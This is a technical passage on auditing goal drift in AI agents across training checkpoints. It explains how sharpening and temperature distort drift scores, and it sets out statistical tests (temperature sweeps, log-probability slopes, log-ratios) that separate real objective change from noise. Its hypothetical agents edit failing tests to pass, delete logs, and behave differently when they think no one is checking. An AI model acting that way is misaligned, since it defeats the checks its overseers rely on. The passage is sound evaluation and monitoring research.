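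In the coding example, the effect of temperature depends on where the six repairs diverge. A temperature of 0.5 raises the honest rate from 60% to 69% if all six begin with the same token and the shortcut begins with another, but lowers it to 27% if each repair begins with a different token that settles the choice. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives another two-token example, in which squaring the probabilities of complete outputs gives a probability of 0.213 for outputs that begin with a particular uncertain token, while a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.308. An auditor who lowers the early checkpoint's temperature to imitate sharpening may therefore miss a flip that sharpening complete outputs would produce.

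Real models show a related effect. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) raised the probabilities of complete answers to the fourth power, then chose each final answer by a vote among eight samples. Scores fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In a representative case, correct answers gained probability overall, but the strongest wrong answer gained more. The experiments sharpened the models' outputs without training them, and they measured reasoning rather than goals. They therefore show that the mechanism can matter, but not how often it affects drift audits.

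Yang and colleagues also found that the same exponent changed the output distribution much more for some prompts than for others. For slight sharpening, the change is roughly proportional to the variance of the log-probabilities of the model's complete answers. A few prompts could therefore cause most of the change in an average drift score. Auditors can check for both problems by reporting results for each prompt and recording which outputs fall into each category.

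### Percentages or log-odds

Log-odds don't saturate near 0% and 100% as raw percentages do, but sharpening multiplies them by k. The table shows three two-way choices before and after sharpening with k = 2.

| Rate before | Rate after | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 5 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 90% | 15 | 1.10 |
| 95% | 99.7% | 5 | 2.94 |

All three choices underwent the same sharpening, but the middle one seems to have changed most in percentage points, while the one that was already the most one-sided changed most in log-odds.

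Sharpening can shrink a gap in percentage points while widening it in log-odds. Suppose an agent takes an action in 90% of runs when it believes that nobody will check its work, and in 99% when it expects a check. After sharpening with k = 2, the rates are 98.8% and 99.99%. The gap shrinks from 9 percentage points to 1.2, but doubles in log-odds, from 2.4 to 4.8. An auditor using percentage points could report that the agent had become less sensitive to checks, while one using log-odds could report that it had become twice as sensitive. The score that Højmark and colleagues used on the o3 checkpoints is also a difference in log-odds, so sharpening could enlarge it too.

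Log-odds are also hard to estimate from a few runs. If an agent never deviates, its estimated log-odds are minus infinity. A common fix adds half a run to each count, but the estimate then depends on the number of runs. With no deviations, it is −3.0 after 10 runs and −3.7 after 20, even if the agent is the same.

Researchers who study human choices face the same scale problem. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?*, a study of how people choose a mode of transport, explains that comparisons between data sets must allow for differences in the scale parameter, which reflects how random the choices are. Researchers typically fix the scale for one data set and estimate it for the others. *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* warns that even adding explanatory variables to a logistic model implicitly changes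 its scale, so the coefficients cannot be compared across models.

If an auditor fits a logistic model to each checkpoint and compares the coefficients, sharpening can change them even when the goal has stayed the same. Dividing each checkpoint's log-odds by the log-odds of a sound anchor choice at that checkpoint would remove a sharpening factor common to both.

### Which scores move, and in which direction

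The table shows how sharpening alone can affect different scores.

| Source of distortion | Scores affected | Effect of sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Negative differences set to zero | Arike and colleagues' scores for actions and inaction | Falls towards zero if runs vary less and pressure has no average effect |
| Changing baseline | Any score measured against the checkpoint's own baseline | Can rise or fall |
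| Compounding over steps | Share of runs with any deviation, time to first deviation, pass rates | Suggests better adherence if deviations are the less likely choice at each step, and worse adherence if they are the more likely one |
| Several outputs in one category | Violation rates, investment shares and log-odds calculated for whole categories | Can rise or fall, and the majority can flip |
| Saturation | Raw rates near 0% or 100% | Rates barely move, and gaps between them can shrink |
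| Growth with sharpening | Log-odds, and differences between them, for two-way choices | Moves further from zero in the same direction, in proportion to k |

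## What does resampling at a fixed temperature control for?

Resampling both checkpoints at a fixed temperature rules out differences in test settings, but it doesn't remove sharpening, because sharpening is a change in the weights. An auditor can also adjust one checkpoint's temperature until the two checkpoints behave alike, but this corrects for sharpening only if training sharpened every choice about equally.

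### Which settings have to match

The auditor runs each prompt many times with both checkpoints through the same scaffold, which is the software that connects a model to its tools. Both checkpoints must also use the same temperature and the same top-k and top-p settings, which discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

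Mismatched settings can produce large false differences. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. With the same weights and scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and zero, but solved 63.5% of the tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in another.

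The temperatures of other models in the test environment can also affect results. In *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark, a language model plays the user. Attacks on the agents succeeded in 28.4% of trials with the simulated user at a temperature of 0 and in 27.0% at 1, but the difference was not significant. In one of the benchmark's domains, however, the agents' success rate rose by 15 percentage points. An auditor who reports results by type of task should therefore fix the simulated user's temperature as well.

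### Sharpening survives any shared temperature

The main limitation is that sampling at a fixed temperature "confounds the policy with its effective temperature" (*Entropy Regularization*, 2026). If the late checkpoint's logits are k times the early one's, its log-odds are also k times as large at any shared temperature. The two policies match only when the late checkpoint is sampled at k times the early one's temperature, for example T = k against T = 1.

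The table applies this to the coding agent whose shortcut rate rose from 60% to 77%, where k is 3.

| Shared temperature | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 92% | 23 |
| 1 | 60% | 77% | 17 |
| 3 | 53% | 60% | 7 |

An auditor could report a gap anywhere from 0 to 23 points for the same pair of checkpoints, depending on the sampling temperature, so a published gap means little unless the auditor also states the temperature.

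It also helps to know the temperature used in training. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that sampling training attempts at 0.6 put the policy in a low-entropy state immediately on mathematics problems and soon afterwards on coding problems, and they chose a temperature of 1 instead. If two checkpoints were trained at different temperatures, no single test temperature reproduces the training conditions of both. The auditor could test each checkpoint at both temperatures.

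### Searching for a temperature that restores the old behaviour

In a temperature sweep, the auditor keeps the early checkpoint at T = 1 and runs the late checkpoint at many temperatures, looking for a single temperature at which the two agree on every prompt. For a two-way choice that depends on a single token, the matching temperature is the late checkpoint's log-odds divided by the early checkpoint's. The table shows four such choices by a hypothetical agent.

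| Choice | Early rate | Late rate | Matching temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a failing test | 60% | 77% | 3 |
| Renames a variable | 30% | 7% | 3 |
| Sends an e-mail without asking | 70% | 78% | 1.5 |
| Deletes a log file | 40% | 60% | none |

The first two choices both return to their early rates at T = 3, as expected if they sharpened equally. The e-mail choice sharpened by a factor of only 1.5, so at T = 3 its rate would fall to 60%, well below its early rate of 70%. No single temperature restores the early rates of all of the first three choices, even though sharpening is the only change in each. This problem is realistic because entropy falls further on some kinds of prompt than on others.

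The log-file choice is different because its rate has crossed 50%. Changing the temperature can't move the rate back across 50%, so sharpening can't explain the reversal, although exponential tilting under an unchanged reward could.

A successful temperature sweep is more informative than a failed one. If one temperature restores the early rates on many varied choices, sharpening is enough to explain the change. An equal strengthening of every preference would also explain it, and resampling can't distinguish the two. If no temperature restores them, the cause could be uneven sharpening, tilting or a changed objective.

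The rates have to agree on each prompt as well as in total. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* compares how Qwen3-4B and a version trained with reinforcement learning perform on a mathematics competition. With samples pooled from several temperatures, the original model solved as many problems as the trained one. But the original failed on questions 14, 15 and 28, and the trained one on 13, 14 and 15.

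High temperatures can also make the agent fail at its task. In a sweep in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026), the number of programming problems solved rose from 42 at T = 0.85 to 64 at T = 1.5, then fell to 34 at T = 2.5 as the outputs degraded. An auditor who needs T = 3 may be comparing a working agent with an incoherent one. It is safer to sample the early checkpoint at T = 1/3 and compare it with the late one at T = 1.

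Models also differ in how well they perform at high temperatures. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a base model's performance dropped above T = 1, while that of the version trained with reinforcement learning stayed fairly stable. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), models trained to minimise entropy directly did worse on mathematics as the temperature rose, whereas models trained with reinforcement learning often did better. A difference in behaviour between models at high temperature may therefore reflect lost competence rather than different preferences.

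### Why temperature affects trajectories unevenly

If training multiplied the logits by k in every context, sampling at T = k would restore the early policy exactly, however long the trajectory. Training could instead have sharpened the probabilities of complete trajectories. Temperature can't reliably undo that because, as *Power-SMC* (2026) explains, it renormalises the probabilities at every token. The log-probability of a trajectory y at temperature T is

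log q(y) = (1/T) × log p(y) − Σₜ log Zₜ

Here p(y) is the trajectory's probability at T = 1, and Zₜ is the sum of the next-token probabilities at step t, each raised to the power 1/T. The first term scales every trajectory's log-probability by the same factor. The second depends on how uncertain the policy was at each step, so it favours some trajectories over others.

The earlier agent had one kind of shortcut and six kinds of honest repair, and its shortcut rate rose from 40% to 73% when its complete outputs sharpened with k = 2. If each repair begins with a different token that determines which repair the agent makes, sampling the late checkpoint at T = 2 returns the rate to 40%. If all six repairs begin with the same token, T = 2 lowers the rate only to 62%, and no temperature lowers it below 50%. In the second case, a temperature sweep would fail to recover the original 40% even though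 training had sharpened all the outputs evenly.

The auditor could instead use Karan and Du's sampling method to sharpen the early checkpoint's distribution over complete outputs. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports that this method takes about 8.8 times as much compute as ordinary sampling on a set of mathematics problems.

Training may also change a few decisions and leave most others alone. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests a hybrid that combines two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. Where the two versions agree, the hybrid samples from the original model, and where they disagree, it takes the trained model's most likely token. Given 256 attempts at each of 120 competition problems, the hybrid solved 67.5% at least once, while the trained model alone solved between 58% and 61% at the three temperatures tested.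 This suggests that much of the useful change was in the tokens where the two versions disagreed, a pattern that an even rescaling of logits would not produce.

### Matching entropy on neutral prompts

Choosing a temperature that matches the models' entropies is quicker than running a full sweep. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* includes such a comparison. On one set of mathematics problems, the base model ran at T = 0.6. The model after reinforcement learning had an entropy of only 0.22 at that temperature, so the researchers raised its temperature to 0.9, which brought its entropy to 0.47, approximately the same as the base model's. They repeated the matching for each dataset.

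The auditor should match the two checkpoints' entropy on neutral prompts, which are unrelated to the goal under audit. The auditor finds the temperature at which the late checkpoint's entropy on those prompts equals the early one's, then uses that temperature to sample the late checkpoint on the audited prompts. Matching on the audited prompts could hide goal drift, because a new preference would also change the entropy there.

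Equal average entropy doesn't guarantee equal behaviour. Suppose an early checkpoint chooses the first option 80% of the time on each of two neutral prompts, and training triples the log-odds on one prompt but leaves the other unchanged. Raising the late checkpoint's temperature to about 2.06 restores the average entropy, but the checkpoint then chooses the first option 88% of the time on the first prompt and 66% on the second, instead of 80% on both. An auditor should therefore check that the two checkpoints' choice rates match on each neutral prompt before using the matched temperature on other prompts.

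The auditor also has to decide which entropy to match, and for drift audits the entropy of the agent's decisions is the better target. Wu and colleagues calculated token entropy from the model's next-token probabilities, and answer entropy from how often each final answer appeared in 32 completions. In some of their models, token entropy rose while answer entropy fell. In such a case, matching token entropy would lower the late checkpoint's temperature and probably make its decisions even less varied.

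### What greedy decoding and truncation hide

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sharpening doesn't change which token that is, so, as *Entropy Regularization* points out, it can't inflate a greedy score. If two checkpoints make different greedy choices at a decisive token in the same context, sharpening alone can't explain the difference.

But greedy decoding hides most of what an auditor wants to know. When the agent chooses between a shortcut and one alternative, a rise in the shortcut's probability from 5% to 45% doesn't show up at all, while a rise from 49% to 51% looks like a jump from never to always. Greedy decoding can also misrepresent the agent's usual behaviour. If the agent's six kinds of honest repair begin with different tokens, greedy decoding picks the shortcut every time, even though the agent makes an honest repair in 60% of sampled runs.

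Greedy runs are not reliably identical either, because batching and rounding can change which token ranks first when the top candidates are nearly tied. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations of up to 1.8 percentage points across repeated benchmark runs at T = 0. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was the same for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

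Top-p sampling can remove a rare behaviour from the sampled runs entirely. Suppose an early checkpoint repairs a bug with probability 94% and takes a shortcut with probability 6%. With top-p at 0.95, the repair alone falls short of the threshold, so the shortcut is kept and appears in 6% of runs. Sharpening with k = 1.2 lowers the shortcut's probability to 3.5%. The repair now exceeds the threshold by itself, so top-p discards the shortcut. The auditor would see the shortcut's rate drop from 6% to zero and might conclude that training had eliminated the behaviour. A sweep should therefore run without truncation.

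### How much safety results vary between runs

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how consistently four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refused 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. On average, the label varied between seeds for 7.8% of requests at T = 0 and 19.4% at T = 1.

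Full compliance was nevertheless lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. The average rate can therefore change little even when consistency changes a lot. Entropy collapse might make answers more consistent, whereas a higher temperature makes them less so. An auditor who counted the requests that a model complied with at least once could then report an improvement, even if the average compliance rate had not changed.

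For the Llama model in the study, a single answer agreed with the majority of five answers in 98.7% of cases at T = 0 and in 90.3% at T = 1. These figures overstate the reliability of single tests, because each answer also counted towards the majority. Majority labels are also a poor target for drift audits, because a request counts as refused even if the model complies with it one time in five.

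Some of the variation comes from the judge. Larsen found 154 requests for which one model gave identical answers with all five seeds at T = 0, yet the judge labelled the answers inconsistently for 9 of them. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, reports similar noise. Repeating GPT-5.4's runs three times gave a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points, while judging a fixed set of its transcripts three times gave 0.95. Auditors should use the same judge for both checkpoints and score some transcripts more than once.

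### How many runs an audit needs

A behaviour with rate p has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of never appearing in n independent runs. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. This is the source of the earlier 3% limit for a shortcut that never appeared in 100 runs. Even 300 runs without the behaviour show only that its rate is probably below 1%. The bound applies only to the mix of prompts tested, so 300 runs of one prompt don't limit the rate on other prompts.

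Comparing two rates takes many more runs. To detect a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each checkpoint needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True rates | Runs per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 60% and 77% | about 110 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

With 300 runs per checkpoint, an auditor would expect three deviations at a 1% rate and six at a 2% rate, a difference that chance could easily produce.

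Small differences between common behaviours also take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point difference on their benchmark takes about 9 passes through all 500 tasks, or 4,500 runs per agent. A 1-point difference takes 36 passes, or 18,000 runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a later study of coding agents, follows their advice to choose the number of runs this way. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) shows that models' results over 30 repeated runs overlap so much that comparing a single run of each can even reverse their ranking.

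Sweeps need even more runs, because the matching temperature is a ratio of two estimated log-odds. Suppose the auditor knows the late checkpoint's 77% rate exactly but estimates the early 60% rate from 200 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the matching temperature is then about 1.8 to 10. Estimates are least reliable for choices near an even split, where the log-odds are close to zero. Reading token log-probabilities directly avoids much of this sampling noise.

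### Deployment settings and who can change them

Sampling at a matched temperature helps to explain a change in the agent's behavior, but users encounter the agent at its deployment settings. The audit therefore also has to test the agent with its deployed temperature, truncation and scaffold, and report the resulting rates separately.

For many current reasoning models, deployment settings are the only ones available to outsiders:

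- According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and log-probability settings unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do.
- Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values cause an error.
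- Google Cloud likewise instructs developers to remove all three when they move to Gemini 4.

Some services accept a temperature setting but ignore it, as Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite do, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). A sweep on either model would give the same results at every nominal temperature, and an auditor could mistake this for a policy too sharp for temperature to affect. A prompt with many equally good answers, such as a request for a random number, would help reveal the problem, because the variety of answers should change with the temperature if the service applies it.

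Reasoning effort is now another setting to match. Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so an auditor who didn't set it would compare the two models at different levels. Outside auditors can fix the effort level, but to sweep temperature or match entropy they need open weights, a model that still accepts a temperature, or the developer's help.

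## What do token log-probabilities add to samples?

An auditor can read each checkpoint's log-odds directly from token log-probabilities instead of estimating them from hundreds of runs. These values are precise enough to check whether all log-odds grew by the same factor, as sharpening predicts, or whether all departures from the reference policy did, as tilting predicts. The scale ambiguity remains, because doubling every preference produces the same probabilities as halving the randomness.

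### Scoring the same text under two checkpoints

A language model can assign probabilities to text it did not generate. The auditor feeds in a finished transcript and records the log-probability of each token. Adding these values over the tokens of an action gives the log-probability of that action in that context. Repeating this with the other checkpoint gives a second value for the same text.

The most useful positions to score are matched decision points, where both checkpoints get the same preceding text and the agent could take either of two actions. Suppose a coding agent has just seen a test fail, and one continuation opens the source code while another opens the test file. The auditor scores both continuations under both checkpoints, then subtracts one continuation's log-probability from the other's to get each checkpoint's log-odds. Ordinary runs rarely allow this comparison because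 they diverge after a few tokens and seldom reach the same point again.

Scoring can also measure behaviours that are too rare to sample. Suppose the probability of deleting a log file rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. The log-probability rises from −13.8 to −11.5, which the auditor can detect by passing the transcript through each checkpoint once. Detecting the same change by sampling would take more than a million runs per checkpoint.

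The choice of transcripts can bias the comparison. If they all come from the early checkpoint, the late one will assign them lower log-probabilities on average, whatever training changed, because the expected gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two checkpoints, which is never negative. An auditor who scored only the early checkpoint's shortcuts could conclude that shortcuts had become rarer when only their wording had changed. Drawing transcripts equally from both checkpoints reduces this bias, and so does comparing log-odds instead of single log-probabilities.

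### Detecting a change is the easy part

Log-probabilities respond to changes far smaller than any that would matter in a drift audit. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and request one token of output and the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They do this ten times for each of two models, average each token's log-probability for each model, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They then run a permutation test, shuffling the 20 replies into two random groups many times and counting how often the difference between the groups is larger than the one between the models.

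The team tested this on 58 altered versions of each of five open models, made by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. The method gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a method based on benchmark questions and 67.0% for one that compares sampled text. A single step of ordinary fine-tuning was enough for detection, but all the methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that made much smaller changes to the weights.

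If one step of training on everyday conversations changes the response to the letter "x", two checkpoints hundreds of steps apart will differ. A significant difference between them therefore gives no information about goals. Chauvin and colleagues state that their method can't even distinguish a new model from a change in the provider's hardware or software.

The method is still useful for confirming that a provider serves the same model throughout an audit. The team checked 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a given model) every hour, some for four months or more, and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with open weights, which users might expect to stay the same.

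### The slope test for sharpening

To test for sharpening, the auditor plots each choice's late log-odds against its early log-odds. If sharpening is the only change, every point lies on a line through the origin with slope k. A choice whose preference changed for some other reason lies off the line, and its vertical distance from the line is its residual.

In this hypothetical example, k is 2 and one of six choices has changed.

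| Action | Early log-odds | Late log-odds | Late log-odds if k = 2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before installing a package | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Writes a summary file | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Edits a failing test | −0.5 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Adds a comment | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Splits a long function | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs the tests twice | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Sharpening would have cut the rate of test editing from 38% to 27%, but it rose to 95%.

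The changed choice also affects the estimate of k. The least-squares slope for a line through the origin is the sum of early times late log-odds, divided by the sum of the squared early log-odds, which here is 19/10.5, or 1.81. Test editing still stands out, with a residual of 3.9 against at most 0.4 for the others. But if the same shift of 4 had affected running the tests twice instead, the slope would have been 2.76 and that choice's residual only 2.5. Asking before installing a package, which had only sharpened, would have had a residual of 1.5.

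The median ratio of late to early log-odds is a more robust estimate of k, and it is 2 in both cases. Ratios are unreliable for choices near an even split, so the auditor should leave those choices out of the estimate.

One large residual could come from how that choice was worded. The evidence that the objective changed is stronger when residuals group by content, for instance when 20 differently worded choices about editing tests all lie well above the line while 20 choices about documentation scatter around it. Training can sharpen the model's choices more on some kinds of task than on others, so the auditor should also fit a separate slope for each domain.

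The auditor must also choose which action to list first in each pair. Swapping them reverses the sign of both log-odds, which moves the point to the opposite side of the origin along the same line through it. If the shortcut is first in every pair, a general shift towards shortcuts raises all the points by a similar amount, so the line no longer passes through the origin. If the order varies between pairs, the same shift raises some points and lowers others, and could look like noise.

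### The log-ratio test for tilting

Tilting can reverse a preference under an unchanged reward, so a point far off the sharpening line does not prove an objective change. To test for tilting, the auditor also scores the reference policy and replaces each raw log-odds with a log-ratio, which here means a checkpoint's log-odds minus the reference policy's. According to the tilting formula, this equals the difference in reward divided by β:

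log-ratio = log-odds − reference log-odds = Δr / β

If the rewards stayed fixed and only β changed, each late log-ratio equals the corresponding early one multiplied by β_early/β_late. The points again lie on a line through the origin, with that ratio as the slope.

The next table returns to the agent whose β fell from 1 to 0.25, which should give a slope of 4.

| Action | Reference log-odds | Early log-odds | Late log-odds | Early log-ratio | Late log-ratio |
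|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut | −2.2 | −1.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 4 |
| Adds a comment | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Names a variable "count" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes a log file | −4.6 | −3.6 | 3.4 | 1 | 8 |

No line through the origin fits the raw log-odds of even the top three choices, and the shortcut seems to have reversed. The log-ratios of those three choices all fit a slope of 4, so a smaller β explains them. It doesn't explain the log deletion, which should have reached a log-odds of −0.6, or 36% of runs, but happened in 97%.

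Sharpening and tilting can also occur together. If each checkpoint sharpens the reference policy by some factor and adds some multiple of the same rewards, as in the combined formula from Wang and colleagues, then

late log-odds = u × early log-odds + v × reference log-odds

The auditor can estimate u and v by regression without an intercept. Sharpening between the checkpoints gives v = 0, and tilting gives u + v = 1. In the table, u = 4 and v = −3 fit every choice except the log deletion. A residual is a change that sharpening and tilting together don't explain. The extra coefficient makes it easier to fit a real change by accident, so the auditor needs many more choices than coefficients.

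Real training can violate the assumption of one β for all choices. In the simplified theory from Cui and colleagues, logits change in proportion to the advantage, which is zero when all attempts at a prompt earn the same score. Their experiments removed prompts that the model always or never solved. An easy prompt may therefore stop contributing early in training while a harder one keeps pushing the policy towards reward. The log-ratios would then grow by different factors even though the reward function stayed the same. Auditors can look for this by checking whether residuals follow prompt difficulty more closely than prompt content.

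### The same problem in consumer research

The slope test comes from research on how people choose products. A group that chooses more consistently gets larger logit coefficients, even if its preferences are the same as another group's. Marketing researchers were already comparing these coefficients without an appropriate test, so Swait and Louviere proposed one that standard software could run in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison* (1993).

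In the graphical version, described by Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999) in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, they plot one group's coefficients against the other's and look for a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the ratio of the two scales. They cite a study of rail and car travel in the Netherlands in which coefficients from people's ratings of hypothetical trips were proportional to those from their actual choices, with a ratio of 0.27. They regard the graph only as a diagnostic aid because it ignores the error in each estimate.

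The formal test compares how well several models fit the data. A model's log-likelihood, LL, is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed choices. Sawtooth Software's *Statistical Testing* sets out the procedure:

1. Fit each group separately, which gives LL₁ and LL₂.
2. Fit both groups with the same preferences, but let the second group have its own scale. This gives LL_μ.
3. Fit both groups with the same preferences and the same scale, which gives LL_P.

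Two statistics follow:

A = −2 [LL_μ − (LL₁ + LL₂)]

B = −2 [LL_P − LL_μ]

A large value of A means that the groups' preferences differ by more than a change of scale. If A is small, B tests whether the scales differ. With K preference coefficients, the separate models have 2K free parameters and the shared model has K + 1, so the auditor compares A with a chi-square distribution that has K − 1 degrees of freedom. Hensher and colleagues give the same number, but Sawtooth Software prints K + 1, which would make the test reject too rarely. B has one degree of freedom.

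For the six choices in the sharpening example, K is 6 and the 5% threshold for A is 11.1. If the auditor ran each choice 100 times with each checkpoint and the counts matched the true rates, A would be about 48, and the test would clearly reject sharpening as the full explanation. The procedure stops once it finds different preferences, so it would not estimate how much sharpening had also occurred. An auditor who suspects both changes still needs the slope and the residuals.

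This literature's advice to leave a choice model's constants out of the comparison does not suit drift audits. Hensher and colleagues exclude the constants because they absorb unmeasured influences on choice, which can differ between data sets. In an audit, both checkpoints face identical prompts, so a constant can represent a general leaning towards shortcuts, which the auditor wants to detect.

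Hensher and colleagues report more than a dozen applications of the test with few serious rejections, and take this as evidence that preferences are often stable across data sources. Later work suggests that the test can miss real differences. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, analysed a marine conservation survey of 318 people and separated out 68 who seemed to have answered at random. When the scale was free to vary, the test could not reject the hypothesis that these 68 shared the others' preferences, because the model could fit their answers by multiplying those preferences by a number close to zero.

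They also simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing between options with four attributes. One group cared about all four and the other about only two. The test again failed to reject the hypothesis that the groups shared the same preferences (p = 0.9995), with the second group's scale at 0.32 of the first's. The first group cared only weakly about the two attributes the second group ignored, so shrinking those preferences to a third made them hard to distinguish from zero. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting every group's rescaled preferences, which would have revealed both problems.

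More flexible models do not necessarily solve this. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* lets both scale and preferences vary between people, but Davis and colleagues cite Hess and Rose's warning that variation attributed to one may be indistinguishable from variation in the other. For an auditor, a good fit to the sharpening line is convincing only if the choices include strong early preferences in both directions, because choices near the origin fit almost any slope.

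### How much of the change one temperature explains

Significance tests have the opposite problem with log-probabilities, which contain so little sampling noise that even a trivial departure from the line counts as significant. The size of the departure matters more, and one measure of it is the share of the divergence between the checkpoints that a single temperature removes.

The KL divergence of a distribution Q from a distribution P is

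KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

The auditor calculates KL(late‖early) at each decision point and averages the results. The next step is to find the temperature T for the early checkpoint that makes this average as small as possible:

share explained = 1 − (average KL at the best T) / (average KL at T = 1)

The share is 100% for pure sharpening and zero when a temperature doesn't help at all. In the six-choice example, it would be 100% if test editing had sharpened like the rest, but the reversal lowers it to 9%. A low share can come from one large change, as it does here, or from many small ones, and the auditor has to look at the residuals to find out which.

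The result also depends heavily on which checkpoint's temperature the auditor adjusts. The table compares lowering the early checkpoint's temperature with raising the late one's, using KL(early‖late) for the late-checkpoint adjustment.

| Checkpoint adjusted | Best T | Average KL at T = 1 | Average KL at best T | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.69 | 0.178 | 0.162 | 9% |
| Late | 3.0 | 0.284 | 0.059 | 79% |

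Softening the late checkpoint looks much more successful because it moves every choice towards an even split, including the one that reversed. At T = 3, the late checkpoint edits the test in 73% of runs instead of 95%. That is closer to the early rate of 38%, but it is still above 50%, so the reversal remains. An auditor who reported only the 79% could dismiss a real reversal as mostly sharpening. Adjusting the early checkpoint is the safer default, and the auditor should choose which checkpoint to adjust before seeing the results.

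The average should cover only decision points. In a 2,000-token transcript, most of the divergence may come from changes in phrasing. A temperature that explained the phrasing well would then account for a high share of the divergence, even if the one decisive token had reversed.

### When the reasoning settles the choice

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the chain of thought ends with a decision to edit the test, either checkpoint is nearly certain to edit it. Scoring the action after a fixed chain of thought therefore measures whether a checkpoint follows the stated plan, but does not detect changes in how often it makes such a plan.

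The auditor needs the probability of the action averaged over the reasoning that each checkpoint would produce:

P(action | prompt) = Σᵣ P(r | prompt) × P(action | prompt, r)

Here r is a possible chain of thought. There are too many chains to list, so the auditor samples some from each checkpoint, scores the action after each one and averages the probabilities. Averaging the log-odds instead would give the wrong answer. Suppose the auditor samples ten chains, and the shortcut has a probability of 0.1% after each of nine and 90% after the other. The average probability is 9.1%, but the average log-odds corresponds to a probability of only 0.25%.

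This brings back some of the sampling noise that log-probabilities had removed. If one chain in 10,000 leads to a shortcut, a sample of 100 chains has a 99% chance of containing none that do. The auditor could deliberately generate chains that favour the shortcut, then weight each by how much more likely it is under the checkpoint than under the procedure that generated it. But small differences accumulate over long text, so an average log-probability gap of 0.01 per token changes the weight of a 1,000-token chain by a factor of about 22,000. A few chains can then dominate the estimate.

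Noise in the early log-odds also lowers the estimated slope. If those log-odds in the six-choice example had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, a true slope of 2 would appear on average as about 1.75 across many such choices. The auditor would underestimate sharpening and might mistake the rest of its effect for a new preference.

Swapping chains of thought between checkpoints can help locate a change in behavior. Suppose the early checkpoint takes a shortcut in 20% of runs and the late one in 60%. If the late checkpoint takes it in only 22% of runs when given the early one's reasoning, most of the change is in what the model writes before it acts. If it still takes the shortcut in 58% of runs, it responds differently to the same reasoning. Neither result identifies the model's objective, but either one shows the auditor which part of the transcript to examine.

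### One action in many wordings

An agent can edit a test file with several different commands and describe the edit in many ways. A transcript contains only one version, so its log-probability understates how likely the action is. That log-probability can also change when the action's total probability stays the same. Suppose an early and a late checkpoint both edit the test in 20% of runs, but one command accounts for half of the early checkpoint's edits and a tenth of the late one's. The command's probability falls from 10% to 2%, and an auditor who scored only that command would report a fivefold drop in test editing.

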